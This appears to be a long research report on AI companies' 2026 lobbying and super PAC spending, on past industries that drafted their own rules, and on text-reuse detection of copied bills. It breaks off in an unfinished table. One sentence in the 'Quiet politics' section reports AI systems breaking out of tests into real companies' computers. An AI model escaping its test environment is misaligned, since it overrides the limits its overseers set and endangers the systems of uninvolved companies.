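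Filings under California's campaign rules can also show who owns a campaign's funder. In a statement filed for the committee behind the children's ballot measure, OpenAI (2026) reported that OpenAI Global, LLC owns 99 percent of the company paying for the campaign, and that Microsoft is one of OpenAI Global's two owners. Federal lobbying forms cover foreign owners and affiliated organisations, but they would not normally show this chain of ownership.

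### What the companies spent

Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, published company totals for the first quarter of 2026 compiled by Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics. The Norwegian site digi.no relayed the *Financial Times*'s totals for the first half of the year in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The table shows spending on all federal lobbying, including lobbying unrelated to AI, in millions of dollars.

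| Company | January–March | First half | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 3.53 | Part of 7.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 2.22 | Part of 7.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | About 2.6 | Part of 7.5 |
| Meta | 7.1 | About 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Google | 4.1 (Alphabet) | About 6.5 | Less than Meta |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | About 5 | Less than Meta |

Meta spent more on lobbying in the third quarter than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined total for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.42 million.

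POGO may have also added the reports of outside firms, which would explain the gap. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client, as Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid did for Anthropic, and the Revolving Door Project notes that OpenAI paid Miller Strategies. A company's own total should already include such fees, so adding them would count them twice. Applying POGO's growth rate to the companies' own second-quarter figures gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter, which is probably the better number to compare with the others.

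None of these totals isolates AI. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that in the first quarter Meta also lobbied on encryption and data flows, and Microsoft on tax and software patents. The form does not divide the money by subject, so any figure for AI alone depends on an assumption about how to divide it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google led that spending, which is consistent with the totals above, in which the two companies most identified with frontier AI are still fairly small lobbyists.

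Lobbying spending is growing quickly. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. The number of lobbyists may matter more than the dollars to a legislative aide who needs someone to explain a technical clause by the next morning.

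### Super PACs and the races of 2026

Election donations are far larger than these sums. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave before the midterms to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. The AI donors funded rival campaigns, though the Center, a watchdog that wants limits on such spending, describes them as a single influence operation.

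Leading the Future, the super PAC opposed to state AI laws, got its money from Brockman and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $40 million to the opposing group, Public First Action, in two payments, the second in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Earlier that month, Stan (2026) had reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Anthropic's contribution was for policy education only. Such a restriction frees other donors' money for campaigning, so it matters less than it seems to.

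Smaller sums came through other routes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). The company also set up AnthroPAC (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). AnthroPAC can give directly to candidates but may take no more than $5,000 a year from each employee.

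Much less than $180 million reached federal races. Molly White, who tracks technology money in elections, put combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, with $170 million of it from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Some groups were saving their money, and a dark money group can also pay for things that aren't counted as race spending.

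The results below come mainly from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the New York primary result comes from Earle. Some of the groups belong to neither main camp. White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group and Guardrails Alliance as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

| Race | AI money | Purpose | Outcome |
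|---|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | $10 million from Anthropic-affiliated groups | For Alex Bores | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million | For Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | For Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000, Public First network | For Rhett Marques in the primary | Lost in November |
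| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000, Public First network | Against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000, Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | $612,000, Guardrails Alliance | Against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000, Public First | For Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won |

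Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is a generous reading, given that Public First's own side lost the most expensive race in the table. Republicans also did badly that year regardless of who paid for their advertising. Democrats took control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. Graham's loss therefore doesn't show whether the money helped or hurt him.

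Win rates are also a poor guide to what money can do, because a super PAC can back candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it supports 80 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50 percent chance, it can expect 86 of them to win even if its money changes nothing. White found roughly this pattern in Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

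### From money to silence

A super PAC can keep an option out of a bill without winning many races if legislators believe they could lose their seats for sponsoring it. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from this fear, and Leading the Future follows the same model.

Suppose a legislator would like to introduce a licensing bill, but a super PAC might attack her for it. She introduces the bill if it is worth more to her than the expected loss from an attack, which is the chance of an attack, times the fall in her chance of re-election if it happens, times the value of her seat. Suppose the seat is worth 100 to her, the bill is worth 2, and the chance of an attack is 50 percent. In a close district, an attack might lower her chance of re-election by 6 percentage points. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.06 × 100, or 3, so she drops the bill. In a safe district,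 an attack might lower her chance by only 1 point, so the expected loss is 0.5 and she introduces the bill.

If every legislator in a close district drops the idea, the super PAC has nobody to attack and the election record shows no spending on the issue. Heavy spending can mean that the threat failed to deter someone. It can also be an investment in the next threat, because other legislators learn from each attack, even a failed one, how likely an attack is (*a*) and how many points it would lose them (*d*). Crypto groups spent $64 million to prevent Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate. If his return persuades the legislator that an attack would lose her only 3 points, her expected loss falls to 1.5 points and the licensing bill comes back.

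So the dollar totals cannot show whether legislators hold back because they expect opposition. Better evidence would be a case in which a sponsor defended a clause, then withdrew or weakened the bill after a threat, and the sponsor's staff recorded the reason. Without such a case, researchers could compare legislators in close and safe districts. If, for example, the share sponsoring strict AI bills rose from 4 to 12 percent in close districts after the 2026 results, and from 10 to 14 percent in safe ones, the extra 4-point rise in close districts would be consistent with legislators there becoming less afraid of election spending against them. News about AI reaches both groups, so it should not explain much of the difference unless voters in close districts also came to care more about AI.

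The known cases of weakened AI bills give limited support to the idea that lawmakers weaken bills in anticipation of industry election spending. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 in response to objections that opponents had stated openly. Sponsors had left out developer liability after the governor vetoed SB 1047, before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. New York's RAISE Act fits the idea better. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Leading the Future started that August, and Governor Hochul, who faced re-election the next year, insisted on a weaker text in December. She may have been thinking of the industry's money, but she may equally have wanted to match California's law, as she in effect did. No public document establishes her motive.

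Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and both camps treated his race as a contest over it. He lost in June. The loss was a clear warning to other state legislators and may have deterred some of them, but it did not remove strong measures from the agenda. Illinois's governor signed the country's first audit law about two weeks later, the FRONTIER Act followed in July, and by early December Congress had proposals to let the government block models, a power well beyond anything in Bores's law.

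The list of sponsors is weaker evidence than it seems that legislators do not fear election spending. Adam Schiff, who wants the government to approve advanced models before release, does not face voters again until 2030. Illinois's audit bill had Anthropic's support, so its backers had a wealthy ally as well as wealthy opponents. The list also cannot include the members whose silence would matter most, those in marginal seats who considered a bill and dropped it.

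In Colorado, by contrast, Manny Rutinel unseated an incumbent with help from the safety-minded groups. That help included $977,000 in the primary from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses mainly on AI regulation and is funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Legislators can learn from this that opposing regulation is politically risky too. If both threats are credible, a cautious member may decide to say nothing about AI, and policy options would drop out of consideration even though neither side wanted silence.

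### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on issues voters ignore. He studied rules on hostile takeovers in several rich countries, where managers could often keep the protection they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians gain nothing by mastering it. Politicians instead defer to managers' expertise, let managers into the working groups that write the rules, and depend on what business lobbyists tell them. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have a reason to learn about it and to side with voters against business. Culpepper measured prominence largely by newspaper coverage.

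He also separated issues by whether the rules governing them are formal or informal. Business does best where attention is low and the rules are informal, because companies then more or less govern themselves. Where attention is low but the rules are formal, business has to bargain with officials. Where attention is high and the rules are formal, political parties get involved and business can lose. Frontier AI followed roughly this path, with voluntary frameworks in 2023, negotiated disclosure laws in 2025, and a partisan election campaign in 2026.

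By autumn 2026 the subject was attracting public attention. POGO lists worries about jobs, electricity prices and isolation, and warnings from people inside the AI companies. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that even the super PACs were changing tactics in response to hostility from voters in both parties. The strongest federal bills then appeared within about a month of the election.

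Culpepper's theory predicts this, though there were other causes too. Over the summer, AI systems had broken out of tests and into real companies' computers, which would have alarmed legislators even if voters had taken no notice. Developers also changed what they asked for. The managers in Culpepper's theory wanted quiet, whereas Anthropic was paying for attention to AI's dangers. Earle even credits its campaign with helping to seed a "panic" in Congress. When a company draws attention to an issue and then gets a law it favours, the attention has not reduced its influence.

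Lobbying spending rose as AI drew more attention. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. It seems likely that they spent more because policymakers had stopped deferring to them without being lobbied, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the companies had more influence than before.

Public attention is uneven. Voters were angry about data centres and chatbots' effects on children, but few had a view on who should license a model's evaluator. A bill can make the front page while most of its clauses get little attention. Adam's Law was about as prominent as a state AI bill can be, and Anthropic still won its exemption. That exemption may be sensible, but it shows that the place to look for developers' influence is in the definitions, thresholds and exceptions that newspapers leave out.

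If Congress passes a law, an agency will probably then spend a year or more writing the detailed rules, with fewer reporters watching and developers supplying much of the technical knowledge. Culpepper's argument suggests that companies that lost in public could win back some ground during this quieter stage.

### What rivalry adds and leaves out

*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the midterm spending as a contest within the industry between competing visions of AI's future. This is more accurate than the account that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, gave POGO. He said elected officials face a situation in which "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $40 million.

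Developers took opposite sides on the 2025 moratorium, export controls and the Illinois liability shield. Google and OpenAI had both pushed for the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. On each issue, officials could hear a well-funded, technically competent case for both sides, and each company had a strong incentive to expose the weak points in the opposing case.

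Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." This may not be Anthropic's reason, but it helps predict which rules companies will back. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 1 percent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.05 percent from one earning $10 billion, so the larger company can support it and gain an advantage over its smaller rival. Under strict liability, a developer's costs grow with the harm its models do, and the companies with the most customers have the most to lose. A large developer gains no obvious advantage from proposing it.

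Competition between developers widens the debate on options where their interests differ, but not on options they all dislike. Suppose Anthropic would accept audits and a court-ordered halt, OpenAI would accept audits and a liability shield, and neither would accept strict liability. Officials would hear expert arguments about the first three options. They could easily mistake that lively dispute for the whole debate, so the narrowing would be harder to notice than if one company spoke alone. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" drew on measures that had already survived this narrowing.

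A developer's support is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy option to be considered. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but Congress did not enact it. The SAFE draft includes liability for models' unintended actions, which no frontier developer is known to have campaigned for, so its sponsors evidently got the idea, and help drafting it, elsewhere.

Election money is harder to replace than ideas. A candidate who wants a single, light national rule can look to Leading the Future for support, and one who wants audits can look to Public First. A candidate whose main promise is strict liability for both groups' donors would have to rely on groups such as Guardrails Alliance. Guardrails Alliance outspent Leading the Future in North Carolina with $612,000, but that is about a third of 1 percent of what the industry's donors gave.

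## Earlier industries that wrote the terms of their own regulation

AI laws are too new to show how rules that companies helped write turn out. Older industries have longer records, and in some cases private emails or court documents show who wrote what. The best-known cases tend to be industry successes, so this section also covers a state that refused Uber's bill, a ballot measure that cigarette makers lost, and a smoking law that Spain replaced after about five years.

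### Ride-hailing and a new legal category

American cities have long licensed taxis and checked their drivers. Uber and Lyft argued that they were technology companies and that taxi rules did not apply to them. In 2013 California's utilities regulator created a legal category for them, the "transportation network company", and the companies then promoted a model bill based on it across the country. *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024) dates the bill to December 2014 and lists seven subjects it covers, including insurance, background checks and which authority is in charge.

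Wen writes that Uber and Lyft joined ALEC and drafted the bill that month. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) reports that both companies renounced their ALEC membership in 2014, and that NetChoice, a trade group to which Lyft belonged, became the main link. The report comes from two groups that campaign for workers and want cities to keep their powers, but it is based largely on emails between lobbyists and officials.

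City regulation was the main option the bill displaced. Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had taken away some or all of their cities' power over ride-hailing. A university count cited by Mobility Lab is similar, with 33 states overriding cities explicitly and seven in part by August 2017. Texas passed its law in May 2017, and the table shows what three of its cities lost.

| Rule | Austin | Houston | Galveston | Texas law |
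|---|---|---|---|---|
| City permit for drivers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond state inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on driving hours | 12 in 24 | 12 in 24 | No | No |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No | No | No |

States could have set minimum rules for ride-hailing and let cities add to them. Illinois did this, barring cities only from being less strict than the state, according to OnLabor's *State TNC and MC legislation*. Ohio did not let cities add rules. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4925.09* (2018) calls the state's rules a "comprehensive plan" for every aspect of the ride-hailing business. When a county council committee in Cleveland later proposed a 27-cent fee on each ride to help fund public transport, state law made it impossible, Cleveland Scene reported.

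Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on a campaign to replace Austin's ride-hailing rules, or about $200 for every vote they received. Voters kept the rules in May 2016, and both companies stopped operating in the city two days later. They returned a year later, after the state legislature had overridden the city's rules.

The new laws also settled whether drivers were employees, a question few people were discussing. Employees have rights to a minimum wage and unemployment insurance that contractors lack, and drivers were already suing Uber and Lyft over their status. By 2018, laws in 25 states presumed or declared that drivers were not employees. Alaska's labour department had told Uber in 2015 that it must pay into workers' compensation as an employer, but the legislature reversed this in 2017. Borkholder and colleagues could find no public hearing on the 2017 Florida and Texas bills at which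 legislators or the companies raised the question, though somebody may have raised it in private. Even so, this is closer to Bachrach and Baratz's nondecision than anything found so far in the record on AI, because employee status had known supporters and was not discussed at the hearings.

Emails show that in 2015 Uber's lobbyist Robert Klaffky sent a draft bill to Mike Duffey, an Ohio representative, with replies for Duffey to use on sceptical colleagues. A Florida senator's staff sent Uber the first version of their bill and called it "our Uber language". Duffey defended the practice by saying that every bill involves input from the affected industries. Bob Hackett, another Ohio representative, said the taxi industry and others had also helped to draft the bill, according to OnLabor's *Uber successfully pursuing state legislation on independent contractor status*. If Hackett was right,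 Uber had to negotiate over the first draft it had supplied.

### When the model bill spread

Wen compared the model bill with 86 ride-hailing laws from 49 states. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.68. Any two laws on the same subject share a lot of vocabulary, so this figure alone does not show copying. A more useful finding is that laws were closer to the model in states where the companies had more lobbyists, although the size of this effect depended on what other information legislators could get.

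The table gives Wen's estimates of how much similarity rises when the number of ride-hailing lobbyists goes from average to two standard deviations above average.

| Condition in the state | Rise if average or absent | Rise if strong or present |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing on ride-hailing | 294% | 9% |
| Local press coverage of the rules | 172% | 38% |
| Well-paid, well-staffed legislature | 152% | 29% |
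| Lobbyists for taxi companies | 227% | 195% |

The percentages need care because they are measured from a low base. A score cannot exceed 1, so a 294 percent rise must start from about 0.25 or less, far below the average for laws that passed. The base is probably low because Wen's analysis covers every state in every year from 2015 to 2019, and most of those 250 combinations produced no ride-hailing law. The hearings also may not have caused the difference, since legislators who distrusted Uber may have been more likely both to hold a hearing and to write their own text.

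Opposing lobbyists made the least difference. One possible reason is that taxi companies mostly wanted to stop the newcomers, and a legislator who has decided to legalise a service gets little drafting help from people who want it banned.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the outcome "challenger capture", in which a newcomer ignores the existing rules, then obtains separate ones for itself while the old rules still apply to its competitors. They also stress that Uber mobilised large numbers of customers and drivers to lobby for it. This suggests another explanation for the laws, which is that legislators may have overridden cities simply because voters liked the service.

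By the end of 2019, Oregon was the only state in Wen's data without a ride-hailing law. Uber had written or co-written the original draft of a bill there too, but it collapsed in 2017 after news broke that the company had used software to identify city inspectors and refuse them rides. In 2019, city officials gave a reporter another draft that could have overridden Portland's rules (Willamette Week, *Oregon Legislation on Uber and Lyft Might Override Portland Rules*, 2019).

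Uber, now an established company facing newcomers, has started lobbying in New Jersey and Washington, DC, for rules that would require robotaxi services to include human drivers on the same platform. One New Jersey draft would have people handle 85 percent of rides for three years, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) reports that the company also promises to work with cities this time and to be honest about job losses. The human-driver rule would protect some drivers' work for a while, but it would also benefit Uber, which already has the drivers.

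### Tobacco and better ventilation

Cigarette companies more often influenced regulation by supplying an idea than by drafting the text. As evidence grew that secondhand smoke was dangerous, they described smoky rooms as an air-quality problem that better ventilation could solve, which in Cobb and Ross's terms was redefinition. A fan is the obvious remedy if smoke is a nuisance in a badly ventilated bar, where smokers and non-smokers can "accommodate" each other, but if smoke causes cancer in the people who work there, the obvious remedy is to stop the smoking.

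Tobacco industry documents explicitly name smoking bans as the option the companies wanted to displace. In 1991 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, considered research projects whose stated aim was to promote a ventilation standard and "discourage adoption of a smoking ban", according to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* quotes British American Tobacco papers that call accommodation a "route to avoid smoking bans".

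Philip Morris organised an international version through a hotel and restaurant association. Its "Courtesy of Choice" programme helped hotels and restaurants set up smoking and non-smoking rooms separated by ventilation. The association ran the programme, but *The so-called "Spanish model"* found that Philip Morris planned, oversaw and paid for it. A legislator who heard from hoteliers that ventilation worked might reasonably have thought they were independent of the tobacco industry.

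The companies also had reasons to doubt the remedy. In 1990 Philip Morris gave a university researcher $1 million to compare a new filtration system with ordinary ventilation. An internal assessment concluded that nicotine levels might make it impossible to smoke indoors with the system running. The next year, the company and its public relations firm told the press that early experience showed a tenfold reduction in airborne material from smoke.

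Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to release their internal files, which changed how health officials judged the industry's voluntary promises. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a major company based in Britain. The document shows that cigarette makers knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work. They promoted the codes to avoid binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

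For a time, ventilation served as a substitute for smoking bans. Spain's 2005 law let bars and restaurants keep smoking areas, and Chile adopted a similar law the next year. Several other Latin American countries passed laws with exceptions for smoking areas or ventilation. In 2010, Spain banned smoking in bars and restaurants, though it still allowed smoking in up to 30 percent of hotel rooms. Chile had not done the same by April 2012, according to *Smokefree Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean*.

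The tobacco industry tried to replace California's rules by sponsoring Proposition 188, a 1994 ballot measure that would have repealed stricter tobacco laws and blocked a statewide ban on smoking in bars. Voters rejected it. Stanton Glantz, who studied the campaign, concluded that the companies nearly tricked voters into repealing their own protections, according to CancerNetwork's *New tobacco industry strategy*. Glantz was a prominent campaigner against smoking, but the measure's title, the California Uniform Tobacco Control Act, supports his conclusion because few people would expect an act with that name to weaken tobacco control.

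### Citigroup's 85-line bill

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required banks to move some of their riskier derivatives trading into separate companies without federal deposit insurance. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates or crop prices. Supporters of this "push-out" rule thought banks should fund such trades with private money, without a public guarantee.

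Some Republicans wanted to abolish the rule. When others objected, Citigroup's lobbyists circulated a compromise that kept the rule but exempted many kinds of trade, as Lipton and Protess reported in The New York Times (2013). The compromise would have greatly weakened the existing law, but it looked moderate next to abolition. A company can gain in this way from a more extreme proposal, even one it had no part in.

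The Times found that more than 70 of the 85 lines in the House committee's version of the bill reflected Citigroup's recommendations. People often repeat this figure loosely. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) rounded it to 70 of 85 and applied it to the final House bill, and the headline of Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013) went further. The lines that reflected Citigroup's recommendations were not necessarily written by the bank. The evidence for near-verbatim copying covers two crucial paragraphs, which Citigroup had prepared with other banks and in which lawmakers changed two words to make them plural. Mother Jones published the draft, so readers can check the wording themselves.

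The reporters had the emails in May 2013, five months before the House voted. The House still passed the derivatives bill, with 70 Democrats in favour and 119 against. MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) found that the Democrats who supported it had received more from Citigroup and other financial institutions than those who opposed it. Banks also give to legislators who already agree with them, so the donations may not have changed any votes.

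The Senate did not take up the bill. But in December 2014, congressional leaders put nearly the same exemption into a large spending bill that Congress needed to pass to keep the government open, and the exemption became law.

### Virginia's privacy law

In early 2021 Virginia became the second state, after California, to pass a general consumer privacy law. It lets people see and delete the data that companies hold about them and opt out of some uses, such as targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The law displaced the option of a stricter one that would have let people sue companies themselves or required companies to get permission before using most data.

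Accounts differ on who wrote the Virginia bill. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* cites an earlier report that Amazon was the original author, with input from Microsoft. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* also names Amazon as the author, drawing on confidential company documents. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the bill, traced it to a proposal in Washington State that large technology companies had backed for two years. These accounts could all be right if Amazon adapted the Washington proposal, which had already failed twice in that state's legislature, for Virginia, where the bill passed on the first attempt.

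Wyrich notes in *Lawmakers push for federal data privacy law* that Amazon persuaded a Democratic state legislator in Virginia to introduce the bill. Reuters found that the company had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years. It also found that Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

By April 2021 The Markup had identified 14 states with privacy bills built on the law's framework or on weaker ones. Issue One's *Data Privacy Report* (2023) found that lobbyists overwhelmed small, part-time legislatures in Alaska and Utah, while technology and healthcare companies gradually weakened an initially strong bill in Connecticut. Results in Washington, Montana and Maine were more mixed.

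After Reuters published its investigation in November 2021, five members of Congress called for a federal privacy law. Amazon said it also wanted one, to replace a "patchwork" of state rules. According to NDTV, Amazon wanted the law to require transparency, let people see and delete their data, and ban the sale of personal data without consent. Both sides asked for a federal privacy law, but the laws they had in mind could differ greatly in strictness.

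### How people found out

In each case, someone obtained papers that the authors had not meant to publish. The table adds Anthropic's draft bill for comparison.

| Case | What revealed the industry's part | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio ride-hailing law | Emails between a lobbyist and a legislator | More than two years after the lobbyist sent the draft |
| Tobacco ventilation | Company files released in lawsuits | Years into the campaign |
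| Citigroup's text | Emails and a draft that reporters obtained | Five months before the House vote |
| Virginia privacy law | Press reports, then confidential Amazon documents | About a month after passage, then that November |
| Anthropic's draft | Leak to *Politico* | Before anyone had introduced it |

Lobbying disclosures did little to reveal who had written Virginia's privacy bill. The state does not require lobbyists to name the bills they work on, though some do so voluntarily. Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2307* lists 17 organisations that disclosed lobbying on the bill, including Amazon, Volkswagen and a gas company in Roanoke, but does not show that one of them had written it.

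These sources also support different conclusions. An email with a draft attached shows who supplied the text, but the sender may have believed it was good policy. Only the tobacco files show at length what an industry was trying to prevent and what it privately thought of its own remedy. For AI, Anthropic's leaked draft is the same kind of evidence as such an email.

As with leaked AI bills, the record leaves out drafts that stayed private, and the known cases may come mainly from careless lobbyists, unusually open states or industries that lost in court. A later count of copied state bills by *USA Today* and its partners avoids part of this problem because it starts from the bills themselves.

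Early exposure does not guarantee change. The House passed Citigroup's text even after the press had identified its source, while Anthropic promised to revise its draft within days. Anthropic depended more than Citigroup did on a reputation for taking safety seriously, and its critics included people it would have counted as allies.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies are now often compared to older industries. Campaign Legal Center likens AI developers' political spending to that of oil and drug companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles, most often attempts to influence public debate or to get around the law. The paper draws lessons from tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, but does not try to measure how far capture has occurred. The same tactic can have quite different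 effects under different conditions.

Regulators' lack of expertise is the clearest parallel between these industries and AI, and the problem is probably worse for AI. Cities had regulated taxis for decades before Uber arrived, and ride-hailing companies did better in state capitols, where fewer officials knew the business. No regulator at any level had experience with frontier models. Wen's results suggest that more staff and public hearings would help legislators more than another set of lobbyists would. This is some reason for caution about relying on rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic to protect the public, though each company can offer legislators a worked-out alternative, which the taxi companies perhaps could not.

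The legal category "transportation network company" took ride-hailing companies out of taxi rules and often out of employment law. "Frontier developer" is also a new legal category, but so far it has added duties instead of removing them. California's SB 53 imposes duties on frontier developers and leaves the general law in place. The two categories would be much more alike if a legislature gave frontier developers an exemption. The liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois would have done this, and so would a federal law that overrode state rules and put little in their place.

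Ride-hailing companies could also leave a city overnight, and riders noticed at once. The threat still worked in 2025. The Independent reported that Uber said it would pull out of Colorado if a bill on ride-hailing became law, and that Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill, partly because it might "jeopardize the continued operation" of the companies there. An AI developer could likewise withhold a model from a state, but the threat would be weaker if its competitors stayed and took its customers. Uber and Lyft left Austin together, which AI developers are less likely to do if they disagree about a law.

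Older industries have also asked for regulation, so doing so sets AI developers apart less than people often suggest. Uber wanted statewide rules, cigarette makers sponsored a tobacco control act, and Amazon says it wants a federal privacy law. Each proposal competed with something stricter that was already in force or under discussion. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 fits this pattern poorly, because there was no stricter frontier law to replace. Anthropic's October 2026 draft fits better, since the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress and the draft would have overridden three state laws. A company's request for regulation is therefore a poor test of its motives.

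Cigarette companies hid what they knew about risk, whereas frontier developers publish test results that show dangers, and their executives warn about catastrophe. Officials who want strict rules can quote these companies. But a developer that is frank about a danger could still overstate how well its remedy works, as Philip Morris overstated the benefits of ventilation. Comparable evidence for AI would be internal documents showing that a developer doubted its safety tests while telling legislators that the tests were good enough to make a licence unnecessary.

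High public attention should also make it harder to pass AI companies' texts unchanged, if Wen's finding on press coverage holds outside ride-hailing. But attention protects a rule only where people can act. Austin's voters paid close attention to ride-hailing and won, but the state legislature then overruled them. The Citigroup exemption drew national coverage before it passed, but it still became law as part of a spending bill.

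The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was also part of a budget bill, but senators could vote on it separately, and they removed it 99–1. Senators had little chance to amend the December 2014 package, with government funding about to run out. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the first case is open amendment and the second is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whether legislators can amend the bill may matter more to the fate of an unpopular AI clause than how many people have heard of the clause.

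## Detecting borrowed text

Leaks and lawsuits have exposed only a handful of the bills that companies helped to write. Computers can search much more widely by comparing thousands of bills with texts from outside groups and flagging any that share long passages. Researchers call this text reuse, and Wen's scores for ride-hailing laws came from such a comparison. The method requires the original text but no insider's emails, and a match does not show how the words got from one document to the other.

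### Preparing the bills

Legislatures publish bills as PDFs or web pages that contain line numbers, page headers and stray symbols. Researchers remove these first, because a line number in the middle of a sentence can prevent a match. Some also reduce each word to its root, so that "publishes" and "published" both become "publish".

Bills also contain boilerplate, the standard wording that legislatures use whatever a bill's subject. Two unrelated bills may both begin "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", and a program that only looks for shared words would count this as copying. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) listed the section headings that usually introduce boilerplate and deleted the text under them, which removed 26,055 of the 175,736 subsections in their collection of congressional bills.

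Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, kept the boilerplate but gave it less weight. They compared each shared passage with 1,000 others chosen at random, using a measure of common vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, and then calculated

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the other passages).

A passage with a raw score of 100 keeps 40 points if its average similarity to the others is 0.6 and 90 points if it is 0.1, so common wording adds little to the score.

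The text that Linder and colleagues want to discount includes common definitions of legal terms. That is sensible for most subjects, but a definition may be the most valuable thing a company contributes to an AI bill. In a collection made up only of AI bills, a company's definition of "frontier developer" would score lower as more states copied it.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose a company's model bill says "large developer shall publish a safety framework" and a state bill says "frontier developer shall write and publish a safety framework". The simplest method breaks each text into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The model bill has five trigrams (runs of three words) and the state bill has seven. They share two, "publish a safety" and "a safety framework".

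The Jaccard score divides the number of shared trigrams by the number of distinct trigrams across the two texts, which is 5 + 7 − 2, or 10. The result is 0.2, where 1 means the texts contain exactly the same trigrams. The score is low partly because the inserted words "write and" break up the trigrams around them.

The Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists have used since 1981 to match genetic sequences, handles insertions better. It finds the best-matching stretch of two texts, allowing for some gaps and substitutions. In this example, each matching word adds 2 points, and each gap or mismatch subtracts 1.

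| Words in the state bill | Treatment | Running score |
|---|---|---|
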